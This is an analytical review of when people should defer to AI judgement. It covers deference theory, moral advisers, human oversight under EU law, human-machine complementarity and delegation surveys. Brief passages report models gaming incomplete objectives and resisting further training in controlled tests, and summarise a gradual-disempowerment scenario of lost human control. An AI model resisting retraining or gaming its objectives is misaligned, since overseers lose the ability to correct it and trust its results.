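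The example assumes that mistakes in both directions are equally harmful, but if the doctor suspects a trapped nerve and the machine disagrees, even a 29% chance that she is right may justify another scan. It also assumes that the doctor's and the machine's errors are independent, which is doubtful if the machine learned from doctors' diagnoses. In the extreme case, the machine errs only when she does. They then disagree in 15% of cases, and she should never override the machine because it is right in all of them. But when they agree, they are right only 82% of the time, compared with 93% if their errors are independent, so a doctor who treats the machine's agreement as an independent second opinion would be too confident.

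### An adviser that applies the user's own values

These calculations need a correct answer to measure judgements against, and it is much less clear what that would be for a moral question. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, try to avoid the problem by having the user supply the values. They start from the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. The artificial moral adviser would share these qualities but take account of the user's own principles instead of applying one morality to everyone.

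Suppose the woman with the spinal condition tells the adviser that she rates her present life at 0.97, which is too high for the operation to be worth the risk of death. The adviser could point this out and remind her that she accepted a similar risk last year for a smaller benefit. She would then have a reason to change her rating or to conclude that last year's choice was a mistake. Philosophers call the result of such adjustments reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and her judgements about cases fit together. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that the adviser would help people reach it and so enhance their moral autonomy. The objection that deference leaves people without moral understanding is weaker here, because she can see how the advice follows from what she said.

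*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* summarises the views of critics of such advisers, who object that values are neither universal nor stable, since experience, culture and relationships keep changing them. These critics would prefer a machine that prompts people to examine their assumptions to one that issues verdicts. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser starts from the individual's values, so the objection about universality hardly applies to it. The objection about stability is more serious. A patient may not know how she rates her present life until someone asks, and the way the machine asks could influence her answer. A machine that only asks questions has the same problem, because it still has to choose which assumptions to question.

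Users with bad values also pose a problem. An adviser that faithfully applied a bigot's principles would make him a more consistent bigot. Designers could rule out some principles in advance, but they would then be imposing their own values on the user, which the proposal was meant to avoid. A few modest limits, such as refusing to help with cruelty, may be worth imposing anyway.

It is also unclear whether today's models could do the job. Snoswell and colleagues found that only 13 of the 69 papers in their survey tested whether a user can steer a model towards a different set of moral values. They also report that models understand moral concepts much better than they act on them. So a model that can describe the patient's values accurately may still give advice that reflects the values it acquired in training.

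### Knowing whom to trust

A person can follow an authority for good reason only if she can tell that it deserves to be followed. Placani calls this the knowability condition, and thinks it is a weak point in Raz's account. For questions with checkable answers, the obvious way to tell is to check its record. If the doctor and the machine in the earlier example judged the same patients, the 15-point gap between them would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, after about 60 cases with known outcomes. A hospital can collect that many outcomes, but a patient considering a single operation can't, so she has to trust the hospital and assume that she resembles the patients in its records.

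Lange points out that an AI system's errors come without the usual warning signs. A human adviser may hesitate, express doubt or give reasons that fail under questioning, but a system can give a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. Because the system is generally successful, users may also assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Published error rates for particular groups of patients would help, since the doctor can take over the patients with implants only if she knows that the machine does badly on them.

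No such record exists for questions of value. Placani also points out that even a person who knows a machine would choose better may have no common scale on which to compare a better outcome with the value of choosing for herself. People can still decide the easy cases, and most would let a machine pick their route to work but not their spouse. Raz's conditions are much less help with the cases in between, such as which career to pursue.

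Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the problem grows with the gap in ability. On Raz's account, people must be able to assess an authority's performance, though they need not follow its reasoning, and Rost doubts that they could do this for a machine far more capable than any human. The difficulty would be greater for some judgements than for others. Anyone can see whether a bridge has stayed up, even without understanding its design, but judging whether an economic policy was better than the alternatives takes skills that most people already lack.

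A machine's reliability is not enough reason to defer to it if it serves someone else. Lange lists freedom from economic pressure among the attractions of AI advisers. A system has no income to protect, but the company that sells it does. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with the principal–agent problem in economics, which arises when a person delegates a task to someone whose motives differ from hers. They think most current AI agents probably have no hidden agenda. But designers can still give a system an incomplete objective, and the system may then score well on it in ways that defeat the objective's purpose. In some controlled tests, models have also behaved strategically to protect their existing preferences from further training.

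An overall accuracy figure can hide a conflict of interest. A machine that wrongly recommended its owner's product in 2% of cases could still be more accurate than any doctor. Defenders of deference can point out that human advisers have conflicts too; some surgeons, for example, earn more when they operate. Societies manage these conflicts through disclosure, legal duties of loyalty and second opinions, and could extend all three to machines. But a second opinion from another company's model may be less independent than it looks if both companies trained their models on much the same data.

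### When everyone defers

Deference can improve each person's judgement and still make a group's judgement worse. Suppose a panel of seven people votes on a factual question, such as whether a dam is safe. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 87% of the time. If all seven instead adopt the answer of a machine that is right 85% of the time, each member becomes more reliable, but the panel's accuracy falls to 85%. With 101 members, the independent majority would almost never be wrong, while the deferring panel would stay at 85%. The independent majority's gain in accuracy with size follows from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

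People read the same news and learn from the same teachers, so their errors are correlated, and a real group has a smaller advantage than it would if their errors were independent. Members can also keep much of that advantage while using the machine if they write down their own answers before seeing the machine's and then count both. But this only works if they keep forming their own answers.

Not all questions are shared in this way. When a million patients each ask about their own condition, there is no vote that deferring could spoil, and a machine that is right 85% of the time makes half as many errors as people who are right 70% of the time. But the machine's errors may be more alike. Doctors who make different mistakes will often catch each other's, whereas if they all follow the same model, its mistake about a rare condition may recur in every hospital, with no differing diagnosis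 to reveal it. How individual decisions to delegate add up across a society is still mostly an open question, and Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose studying it with models from evolutionary game theory.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the most far-reaching version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, create and cooperate. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that came with them. Companies that keep humans in charge of decisions may lose out to competitors that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Losing influence in one area can speed up its loss in another, for instance if companies that no longer depend on workers lobby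 for laws that suit them. People could permanently lose control even if no machine rebels or seizes power.

Delegating decisions can create a collective action problem. Suppose that in a population of one million, each person who delegates her decisions gains 1 unit of benefit, but her delegation also takes 0.000002 units from everyone, herself included, through lost collective control. Each person gains almost a full unit by delegating, whatever the others do. But if everyone delegates, each person gains 1 unit and loses 2. A perfectly loyal adviser would not solve the problem, because it would correctly tell each user that delegating was in her interest.

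There are good reasons to think people could avoid losing collective control. They have dealt with similar problems before, by limiting fishing and pollution through law, and they would still have their votes, their property and machines to help them organise. Whether they would avoid it is uncertain, since voters would have to notice the loss and act on it while governments still depended on them. The size of the loss is also unknown. Delegating a diagnosis may reduce collective control very little, while delegating political judgement may reduce it a great deal, so the argument supports limiting some kinds of delegation more than others.

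### Proposed limits

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), a set of ethical principles for AI, proposes a "decide-to-delegate" model. People should keep the power to choose which decisions they make themselves. They may delegate others when there is a strong reason, such as better results, and should be able to take any of them back. This suits Raz's account well, because it lets a person defer a great deal while still judging when to defer. But it gives her little protection when the machine determines which choices reach her, or when she has lost the ability to make the decisions she is entitled to take back.

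In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks for more detailed limits in American administrative law, which has long dealt with delegation to bodies that know more than their overseers. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Courts often can't tell whether an agency's technical decision was correct, but they can check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Members of the public can comment on proposed rules, and sometimes know things that the agency does not. Caputo also concludes that relying on others' expertise is often sensible, and suggests that AI could research a risk threshold while an accountable person accepts or rejects the result.

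The requirement to give true reasons is the hardest to transfer to machines. A court can question officials and read their correspondence, whereas a model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo is hopeful that methods for inspecting a model's internal workings could eventually offer a better guarantee of true reasons than courts get from human agencies. Rost is less optimistic about highly capable systems. Accountability, the right to contest decisions and the power to shut a system down normally act as separate checks, but they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system, so they could weaken together.

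European law already limits how far decisions can be left to machines. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. A company can't escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine suggests. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article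 22 to spell out when companies may make fully automated decisions.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in medicine, hiring and credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Whether Article 14 already binds a particular system depends on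 that amendment.

The power to override a machine does not by itself make decisions more accurate. If an overseer who is right 70% of the time reverses a machine that is right 85% of the time whenever she disagrees with it, she makes the results worse. She improves them if she knows where the machine is weak, so the requirement to understand its limits may matter more than the stop button. Human oversight can also be worth some loss of accuracy because it makes someone answerable to the people affected. Both laws mainly protect people from decisions that others make about them. If the woman with the spinal condition asks an ordinary chatbot whether to have the operation and follows its recommendation, neither article applies, because the decision is legally hers.

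## The view that humans and machines complement each other

Many researchers think people and machines are good at different things and should divide the work between them. They reject the assumption, common in the arguments so far, that either the person or the machine makes a given judgement.

### From Fitts's list to co-regulation

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on how people and machines should share the work of air traffic control. It included a list of 11 statements, reprinted in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011). According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and precisely, doing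 repetitive routine tasks, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively (including calculating) and doing many things at once. A designer who followed the list literally would automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator.

Fitts and his co-authors limited their comparison to "present-day machines" and warned that they could not foresee what later ones would do. When de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked people about the same abilities for *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, respondents rated machines above humans on detection, perception and long-term memory, three of the six abilities that Fitts had credited to humans.

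Other critics objected to comparing people and machines at all. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued that automating a task removes a human weakness but also creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. For example, an air traffic controller who no longer tracks aircraft herself has to supervise the system that does, which is a different job. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a broad generalisation about what people automate. If they are right, the human side of the list will get shorter whenever machines improve.

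J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later directed government funding for computer research, wanted people and computers to work in closer partnership. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he compared this partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other to survive. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also found that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. One man's record is weak evidence, as he admitted, but it explains his hope that computers would free people to exercise more judgement and attempt better problems.

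In Licklider's division of labour, people set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria, evaluate results and handle very unlikely events. The computer turns the hypotheses into models, tests them against data and does the routine work between decisions. He did not consider a system symbiotic if its operators did only what engineers had failed to automate. However, he did not expect the partnership to be permanent. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede the distant future to machines. He allowed 15 years for using the partnership, but added that it might be 10 or 500.

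Two recent proposals develop the idea in different ways. *Toward Complementary Intelligence* (2026) recommends combining "cognitive AI", which models how people perceive, learn and decide, with "machine AI", which performs well because it is optimised on large amounts of data. For instance, machine AI could translate a person's goals into a cognitive model, or a cognitive model could supply human-like data for training machine AI. The aim is a system that people can interpret, with the scale and precision of machine AI.

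Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, treat a person and her AI system as a single cognitive unit in which each constrains the other. They call this "co-regulation". The person remains responsible for goals, values and the interpretation of context, while the AI recognises patterns, draws inferences and explores alternatives. To protect the person's role, they suggest requiring AI systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on diverse sources. They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated the framework.

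Their proposal also blurs a distinction that mattered to Licklider. They want people to concentrate on functions that are difficult to automate or "irreducibly human", but these may not be the same functions. If a task is merely difficult to automate, people will lose it once someone automates it.

### Three claims under one name

People who say that humans and machines complement each other may be making any of three claims:

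- **Performance:** the person and the machine together do better than either would alone (team complementarity).
- **Skill:** using the machine leaves the person more able to do the task without it.
- **Authority:** the person should set the ends, and the machine should find the means.

Any of these can be true without the others. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) describe a taxi driver who navigates a city very competently with an app but would have negligible navigation skills without it. The app improves her performance but not her skill. A tutoring program could make a student a better translator even if the program alone translates better than the two do together. A patient who insists on her own goals may die sooner than if a machine had chosen for her, but this doesn't show that the machine should have chosen.

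Researchers can test the first two claims by scoring the human-machine pair and the person alone. The authority claim is about who should choose, so evidence about results bears on it only indirectly.

### Tools that teach and tools that replace

In 1991 the cognitive scientist Donald Norman introduced the term "cognitive artefact". His definition, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, covers any device, such as a map, "designed to maintain, display, or operate upon information" to help people represent and work with it. In *The Power of Representation*, Norman argues that the unaided mind is overrated and that people owe their real mental powers to external aids.

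Norman thought that these aids change the task a person has to do, rather than simply amplifying her mind, although to an outside observer she looks more capable at the same task. The philosopher John Danaher illustrates this with a to-do list in a 2016 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Someone who uses one no longer searches her memory for what to do, but she has to write, store and consult the list. Similarly, a patient who asks a machine for a recommendation still has to describe her situation accurately and assess the reply, and she may be better or worse at this than at weighing the options herself.

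In a 2016 essay for Nautilus, David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, classified cognitive artefacts by what happens when someone takes them away. Expert users of an abacus can put it aside and calculate on an imagined one. Krakauer calls such tools complementary and compares them to teachers. He calls a calculator competitive, because a user who loses it is no better at arithmetic than when she started. Danaher adds that she may be worse. He attributes the difference between the two tools to the fact that an abacus's beads show the user the method of calculation, while a calculator hides it.

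Krakauer also counts satellite navigation and machine-learning systems as competitive. He is less afraid of a superintelligent machine than of imperfect apps that choose people's routes and meals, and so weaken their ability to explore options and exercise judgement.

Danaher finds the distinction useful but too simple. He suspects that tools lie on a spectrum, and divides the complementary ones into two types. Some are like training wheels, which a learner eventually stops needing. Others, such as a pen and notepad, remain necessary but don't replace the user's own thinking. Danaher thinks much better with a notepad than without one, whether or not it improves his unaided skill, so Krakauer's test would miss much of its value.

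Danaher also questions whether dependence on a tool is bad in itself. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Writing did reduce the need to memorise, but it also freed time and effort for other kinds of thinking. The novelist R. Scott Bakker used this example against Krakauer, arguing that all tools involve trade-offs and that nobody knows how AI will change the conditions in which people think.

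Danaher accepts that this weakens a general case against competitive tools, but he gives two reasons for caution. Earlier tools left people with other mental work to move on to, but a machine better than humans in every cognitive domain might not. Some activities, such as writing to tell someone that you love them, also have value because a person does them consciously, so having a machine write the message could defeat its purpose even if the message were better.

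Krakauer's categories also take little account of how people use a tool. A student can ask a chatbot to write her proof or to find the gap in one she has written. The same chatbot may be competitive in the first case and complementary in the second.

### The extended mind

Krakauer's test assumes that a person's real ability is what she can still do without her tools. In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) give a reason to doubt this. They argue that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would call thinking inside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape by 90 degrees in their minds, but only about 300 to select and use the rotation button. They often press the button to find out whether a shape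 will fit, as well as to move it into place.

Their best-known example is about memory. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. They identify four features that make this description fit:

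1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is there.

They consider the first three crucial but are unsure about the fourth.

If they are right, delegating a mental task to a tool need not be a loss. Otto has kept his memory, but part of it is now on paper. He would be less capable without the notebook, just as Inga would be less capable without part of her brain, and nobody considers her reliance on her brain a weakness. Clark applies this idea to current AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that humans naturally build thinking systems that include non-biological parts, and that people should judge both the threats and the promise of AI with this in mind.

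A chatbot fits the description less well than Otto's notebook does. It is easy to reach, and some people consult it constantly, but a user cannot already have endorsed a recommendation it has just produced. Accepting the recommendation automatically would help to make the chatbot part of the user's mind, but it is also a careless way to take advice, and Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender.

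The difference matters for the woman with the spinal condition. She might use an app to record how far she walked each day and how she felt, and consult it when deciding how to rate her present life. The app would then work much like Otto's notebook. But if the app rates her life at 0.90, that is a judgement she has never made, and she has reason to question it.

Other versions of the theory fit generative AI better. *Enacting Media* describes a "second wave" of work on the extended mind, which emphasises that tools complement the brain instead of copying its functions. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) propose the term "midtended" for thinking that falls between what a person intends from within and what an external tool adds. A plausible example is a writer who accepts and edits a program's continuation of her sentence,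 choosing to keep words she did not plan.

Supporters of the rival theory, embedded cognition, think that tools influence the mind without being part of it. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* identifies this as the main difference between the two theories. For delegation, this difference may matter less than who is in control. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Ilari, an athlete with ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), whose smartwatch warns him of an anxiety attack and reminds him how to calm down. He already wanted to treat his teammates well, and the watch helps him do so, whether or not it is part of his mind. A device that manipulated him could be just as closely connected to him, but it would reduce his agency.

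Telakivi and colleagues apply the idea only to non-autonomous devices. An AI agent that booked an operation on its own initiative would therefore be a delegate of the patient rather than an extension of them.

In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If a chatbot were part of its users' minds, a company that changed the model without asking them would be altering part of their minds. People who accept the theory therefore have less reason to worry about dependence itself and more reason to worry about who controls the tools they depend on.

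### When a pair can beat the machine

Whether a person and a machine together perform better than the machine alone depends on how often they disagree and how well they settle their disagreements. Suppose each answers the same 100 yes/no questions. The machine is right in 85 cases, the person is right in 75, and both are wrong in 5. At least one of them is right in the other 95, so no method of choosing between their answers can get more than 95 right. In the remaining five cases they give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the mistake.

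The person and the machine are both right in 65 cases, only the machine is right in 20, and only the person is right in 10. The pair therefore starts with 65 correct answers and has 30 disagreements to settle. To beat the machine's 85, it must settle more than 20 of them, or two thirds, correctly. Always siding with the machine would settle exactly 20 correctly.

Now suppose that a better machine is right in 97 cases, the person is still right in 75, and both are wrong in 2.

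| Out of 100 cases | First machine | Better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 74 |
| Only the machine right | 20 | 23 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 2 |
| Ceiling for the pair | 95 | 98 |
| Disagreements | 30 | 24 |
| Share to settle correctly to beat the machine | More than 67% | More than about 96% |

With the better machine, the pair has to settle all 24 disagreements correctly to gain one point over the machine alone. Even a person who is fairly good at spotting the machine's mistakes could lower the score. Suppose she overrules the machine in 80% of the cases where only she is right, and in 25% of the cases where only the machine is right. With the first machine, the pair scores 88, three points more than the machine alone. With the better machine, the same habits give an average score of about 92, five points less than the machine alone. She is no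 worse at spotting mistakes, but she now has 23 chances to overrule the machine wrongly and only one to overrule it rightly.

Trusting the machine the right amount overall is not enough either. If she sided with the first machine in 20 of the 30 disagreements but chose those 20 at random, the pair would score only about 82 on average. Gutoreva and colleagues describe research that distinguishes relying on a machine too much or too little overall from failing to recognise the cases in which it does better than the person.

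A one-point gain may still be worth having. Going from 97 to 98 removes a third of the machine's errors, which could matter a great deal if those errors are missed tumours. The hospital would have to weigh this against the work of examining 24 disagreements to find one mistake. The ceiling applies only when the pair chooses between two existing answers. A person and a machine that plan a research project together may come up with something neither would have thought of alone.

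A designer can sometimes help a person and a machine do better together by making the machine less accurate on its own. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with a model in which the person and the machine each see only some features of a case. The person groups cases that look the same to her and hands over a whole group if she expects the machine to do better on it. The machine then acts without her review.

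One of their examples is an AI agent for booking flights. If users never trust it with business trips, its designer can stop training it on them and improve it on personal trips. In an invented version with 50 trips of each kind, a traveller books 48 business trips and 30 personal trips well. She books the business trips herself and delegates the others:

| Trips booked well | General agent | Specialised agent |
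|---|---|---|
| Business, by the agent alone | 44 | 30 |
| Personal, by the agent alone | 41 | 47 |
| Total for the agent alone | 85 | 77 |
| Total with the traveller | 89 | 95 |

The specialised agent performs worse alone but is a better partner. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the difference between the best partner and the best standalone machine can be arbitrarily large. They also prove that finding the best partner is computationally hard in general, though efficient methods exist for several broad types of problem. Repeatedly retraining a machine for the cases in which people use it does not always find the best design, but it often performed well in their simulations.

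### Whether the human share will shrink

The main objection to the complementary view is that people will have less to contribute as machines improve. In the yes/no example, the cases in which only the person was right fell from ten to one. If they fell to zero, the pair could never beat the machine, and overruling the machine would make the results worse. On this view, complementarity is a temporary stage in automation, as Licklider himself expected.

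How far the human share shrinks depends on which mistakes the machine still makes, as well as how many. If the person were right in all three cases that the better machine got wrong, the ceiling would be 100, and the pair would have to settle more than 25 of its 28 disagreements (about 89%) correctly. People also know things that machines don't. For example, Greenwood and colleagues point out that a shopper can't fully explain her preferences to an AI agent. But machines may gradually gain access to more of this information, so people may not keep this advantage.

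Defenders of the complementary view can appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain by dividing tasks even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can assess 60 scans or write 20 letters to patients in an hour, while a doctor can assess 6 scans or write 4 letters. If the doctor spends an hour writing letters, she saves the machine 12 minutes, in which it can assess 12 scans, twice as many as she could have assessed in that hour.

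This reply depends on machine time being scarce. If the hospital can run another copy of the machine for almost nothing, the 12 minutes she saves are worth almost nothing. The argument also shows only that people may have useful work to do, not that the work will involve judgement. In this example, the machine assesses the scans and the doctor writes the letters. Since robots still lag behind digital agents, comparative advantage could leave people with physical tasks while machines do most of the evaluating.

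A better reply is that people's authority to choose their goals does not depend on their being better than machines at anything. A client can tell an architect what kind of house she wants even if she couldn't design it. Likewise, Raz's independence condition allows the woman with the spinal condition to decide how much risk to accept, however accurate the machine becomes. The 96% threshold is therefore an argument against relying on her to correct the machine's estimates, but not against letting her choose her goals.

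However, a machine that finds the means can also influence the ends, because people often discover what they want by looking at what is available. Licklider wanted computers to help people formulate problems as well as solve them. Gutoreva and colleagues discuss "System 0", a proposed name for the way AI filters information before people start to deliberate. A recommendation system, for example, infers what someone likes and then selects what she sees next, which can change what she likes. They note that System 0 is still theoretical and has not been tested directly, but the possibility shows that a person can set every goal herself without having much independent control over what she wants.

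A broad goal also leaves most of the important choices open. If the woman tells a machine to "improve my health", it has to decide how to trade mobility against pain, or a longer life against a more active one. She keeps authority over her ends only if she settles these questions herself or can tell when the machine has settled them badly. The people who build the system may also influence the answers. *Instrumental succession* (2026) argues that humans and AI are already merging, often on terms set by the commercial and technical decisions of a few powerful people and organisations.

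The same problem arises in science, where the goal may be clear but the work is hard to assess. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* (2026) considers systems that form hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results on their own. Such systems might make valid discoveries that people cannot understand, and scientists would have to decide how much control to keep without holding back useful work. A scientist could still tell such a system to study cancer, but if she couldn't judge which findings mattered or whether a new line of research was worth pursuing, she would control little more than the topic.

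## Surveys: what people say they would delegate

The complementary view leaves people in charge of their goals, and surveys can show whether they want to be. Most respondents say they would give machines a lot of work but seldom all of it, and would keep machines out of some personal matters altogether. It is less clear how much this reflects a wish to keep making their own judgements, because many of the questions also measure what people think machines can do.

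### Nine areas of life

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and showed each respondent one random scenario from each area. The main question, answered on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), was how much of the task the respondent would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task.

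| Area | Average | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages |
| Learning | 2.26 | Summarising academic papers |
| Household | 2.09 | Planning a minor repair |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Adjusting a budget |
| Work | 1.96 | Evaluating job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Finding possible explanations for symptoms |
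| Creative work | 1.93 | Drafting a story or article |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Finding ways to cope with stress |

In 15.0% of the 2,601 answers, respondents would delegate the entire task to AI, and in 16.0% they would delegate none of it. For mental health, 31.8% wanted no AI involvement, while 10.0% would let the AI do everything. Respondents were more evenly split on personal finance, where 18.7% chose none and 17.0% chose all.

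Each area in the table mixes routine work with judgement, so the table does not rank mental abilities. The health tasks, for example, range from tracking daily steps to deciding whether to change a habit. Only about 58 people saw each scenario, which Wheeler and colleagues considered too few to compare individual tasks. People seem warier of delegating in mental health than in travel, but the survey can't show whether they would delegate calculation more readily than evaluation.

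Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate. Respondents who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale scored about 0.47 points higher on how much of the task they wanted it to do, after adjustment for the area, their background and their other answers. Those who had used AI for the same task scored 0.16 points higher. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with a score only 0.08 points lower.

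These are correlations, and people who like the idea of delegating a task may report more trust for that reason. Even if trust causes people to delegate, it would not explain the whole ranking. Trust in the AI averaged 3.32 for travel and 2.49 for mental health. Closing that gap would add about 0.4 points to the score for mental health, less than half the difference between the two areas' scores.

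Privacy concern had no independent effect, although it was high for both mental health and finance. Adjusting for trust may hide part of its influence, since worrying about their data may make people trust the agent less.

Respondents who wanted any AI involvement also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. They asked for help or collaboration in 66.2% of the usable answers, for the AI to carry out the task in 48.0%, and for both in 25.6%. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps control of the important decisions. One respondent, for instance, wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

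Respondents explicitly asked to review, approve or override the AI's work in only 8.8% of these answers. The question didn't mention approval, so others may have wanted it without saying so. The figure shows that some people want to keep authority over the work they delegate, but not that most do.

### People who don't use AI

The sample was unusually keen on AI. About 62% had a positive attitude towards it, and 54% used large language models at least daily. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that only 24% used chatbots at least daily and 51% did not use them at all. Two thirds of the non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

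Leaving non-users out probably affects more than the averages. Among non-users, 54% cited concern about their personal information as a major reason for not using AI. Privacy could therefore strongly affect whether people use AI at all, even if it has little effect on how much users delegate. Wheeler and colleagues could not have detected this because they only recruited people who had already used AI.

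### Tasks at work

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked similar questions about paid work. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks that people can do on a computer, such as assessing the risk of a loan. Workers rated tasks from their own jobs, after considering how much they enjoyed each one and whether they might lose their job if it were automated.

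For 46.1% of the tasks, workers' average rating of whether an AI should do the whole task was above the midpoint. The average reached 4 out of 5 for only 7% of tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work, which is what Licklider had hoped computers would do. Workers in arts, design and media were the least willing to automate, favouring it for only 17% of their tasks. One wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious, but added, "No content creation."

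People who did the same task often rated it differently. After Shao and colleagues accounted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings. The average for a single task is therefore a rough guide, especially because it is usually based on fewer than ten ratings.

Shao and colleagues also introduced a "Human Agency Scale" with five levels:

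- **H1:** the AI agent does the task alone.
- **H2:** it needs a little human input to do its best work.
- **H3:** the person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** it needs human input to succeed.
- **H5:** it cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Workers chose a level for each task, and 52 AI experts judged which level was feasible with current technology. H3 was the most common choice among workers in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts did for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and less for the rest.

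Shao and colleagues interpret this as workers wanting more agency than the technology requires. But the question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is about performance rather than authority. A worker who would happily give up a task might choose H4 because she expects the AI to do it badly, and one who wants to keep a task might choose H1 because she thinks the AI could manage alone. Workers' wishes probably did have some influence on their answers, since they first considered whether a task involved high-stakes decisions. Still, much of the gap could arise because workers know more about their jobs and experts know more about AI. Wheeler and colleagues asked about collaboration in almost the same words, so their results on that question are ambiguous in the same way.

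The experts' ratings have also dated quickly. In early 2025 they mostly chose H5 for only two occupations, one of which was mathematician. By September 2026 AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Personal matters

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asks about parts of life that have little to do with tasks, and its random samples include people who never use AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 73% of whom said that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. About two thirds said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) adds that 60% opposed a role for AI in decisions about how to govern the country.

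The same people were much more open to AI in analytical work. Majorities accepted at least a small role for it in forecasting the weather (74%), searching for financial crimes (70%) and developing new medicines (66%). A majority (61%) also accepted a role for it in identifying criminal suspects, where a mistake could send an innocent person to prison, so high stakes alone don't explain their objections. Respondents seem to have objected more to AI in matters of personal meaning or political choice, where there is often no agreed way to check the answer.

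Pew asked what AI should do in society, so the answers are partly opinions about other people's lives. Someone who has never wanted religious advice may still think that no machine should give it. When Pew asked about respondents' own day-to-day activities, 73% were willing to let AI assist at least a little, but only 13% would let it assist a lot.

In the same survey, 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% in 2024, and 57% felt they had little or no control over whether it was used. Many may have been thinking of systems that employers, companies or governments had chosen for them, so wanting more control does not necessarily mean being reluctant to delegate.

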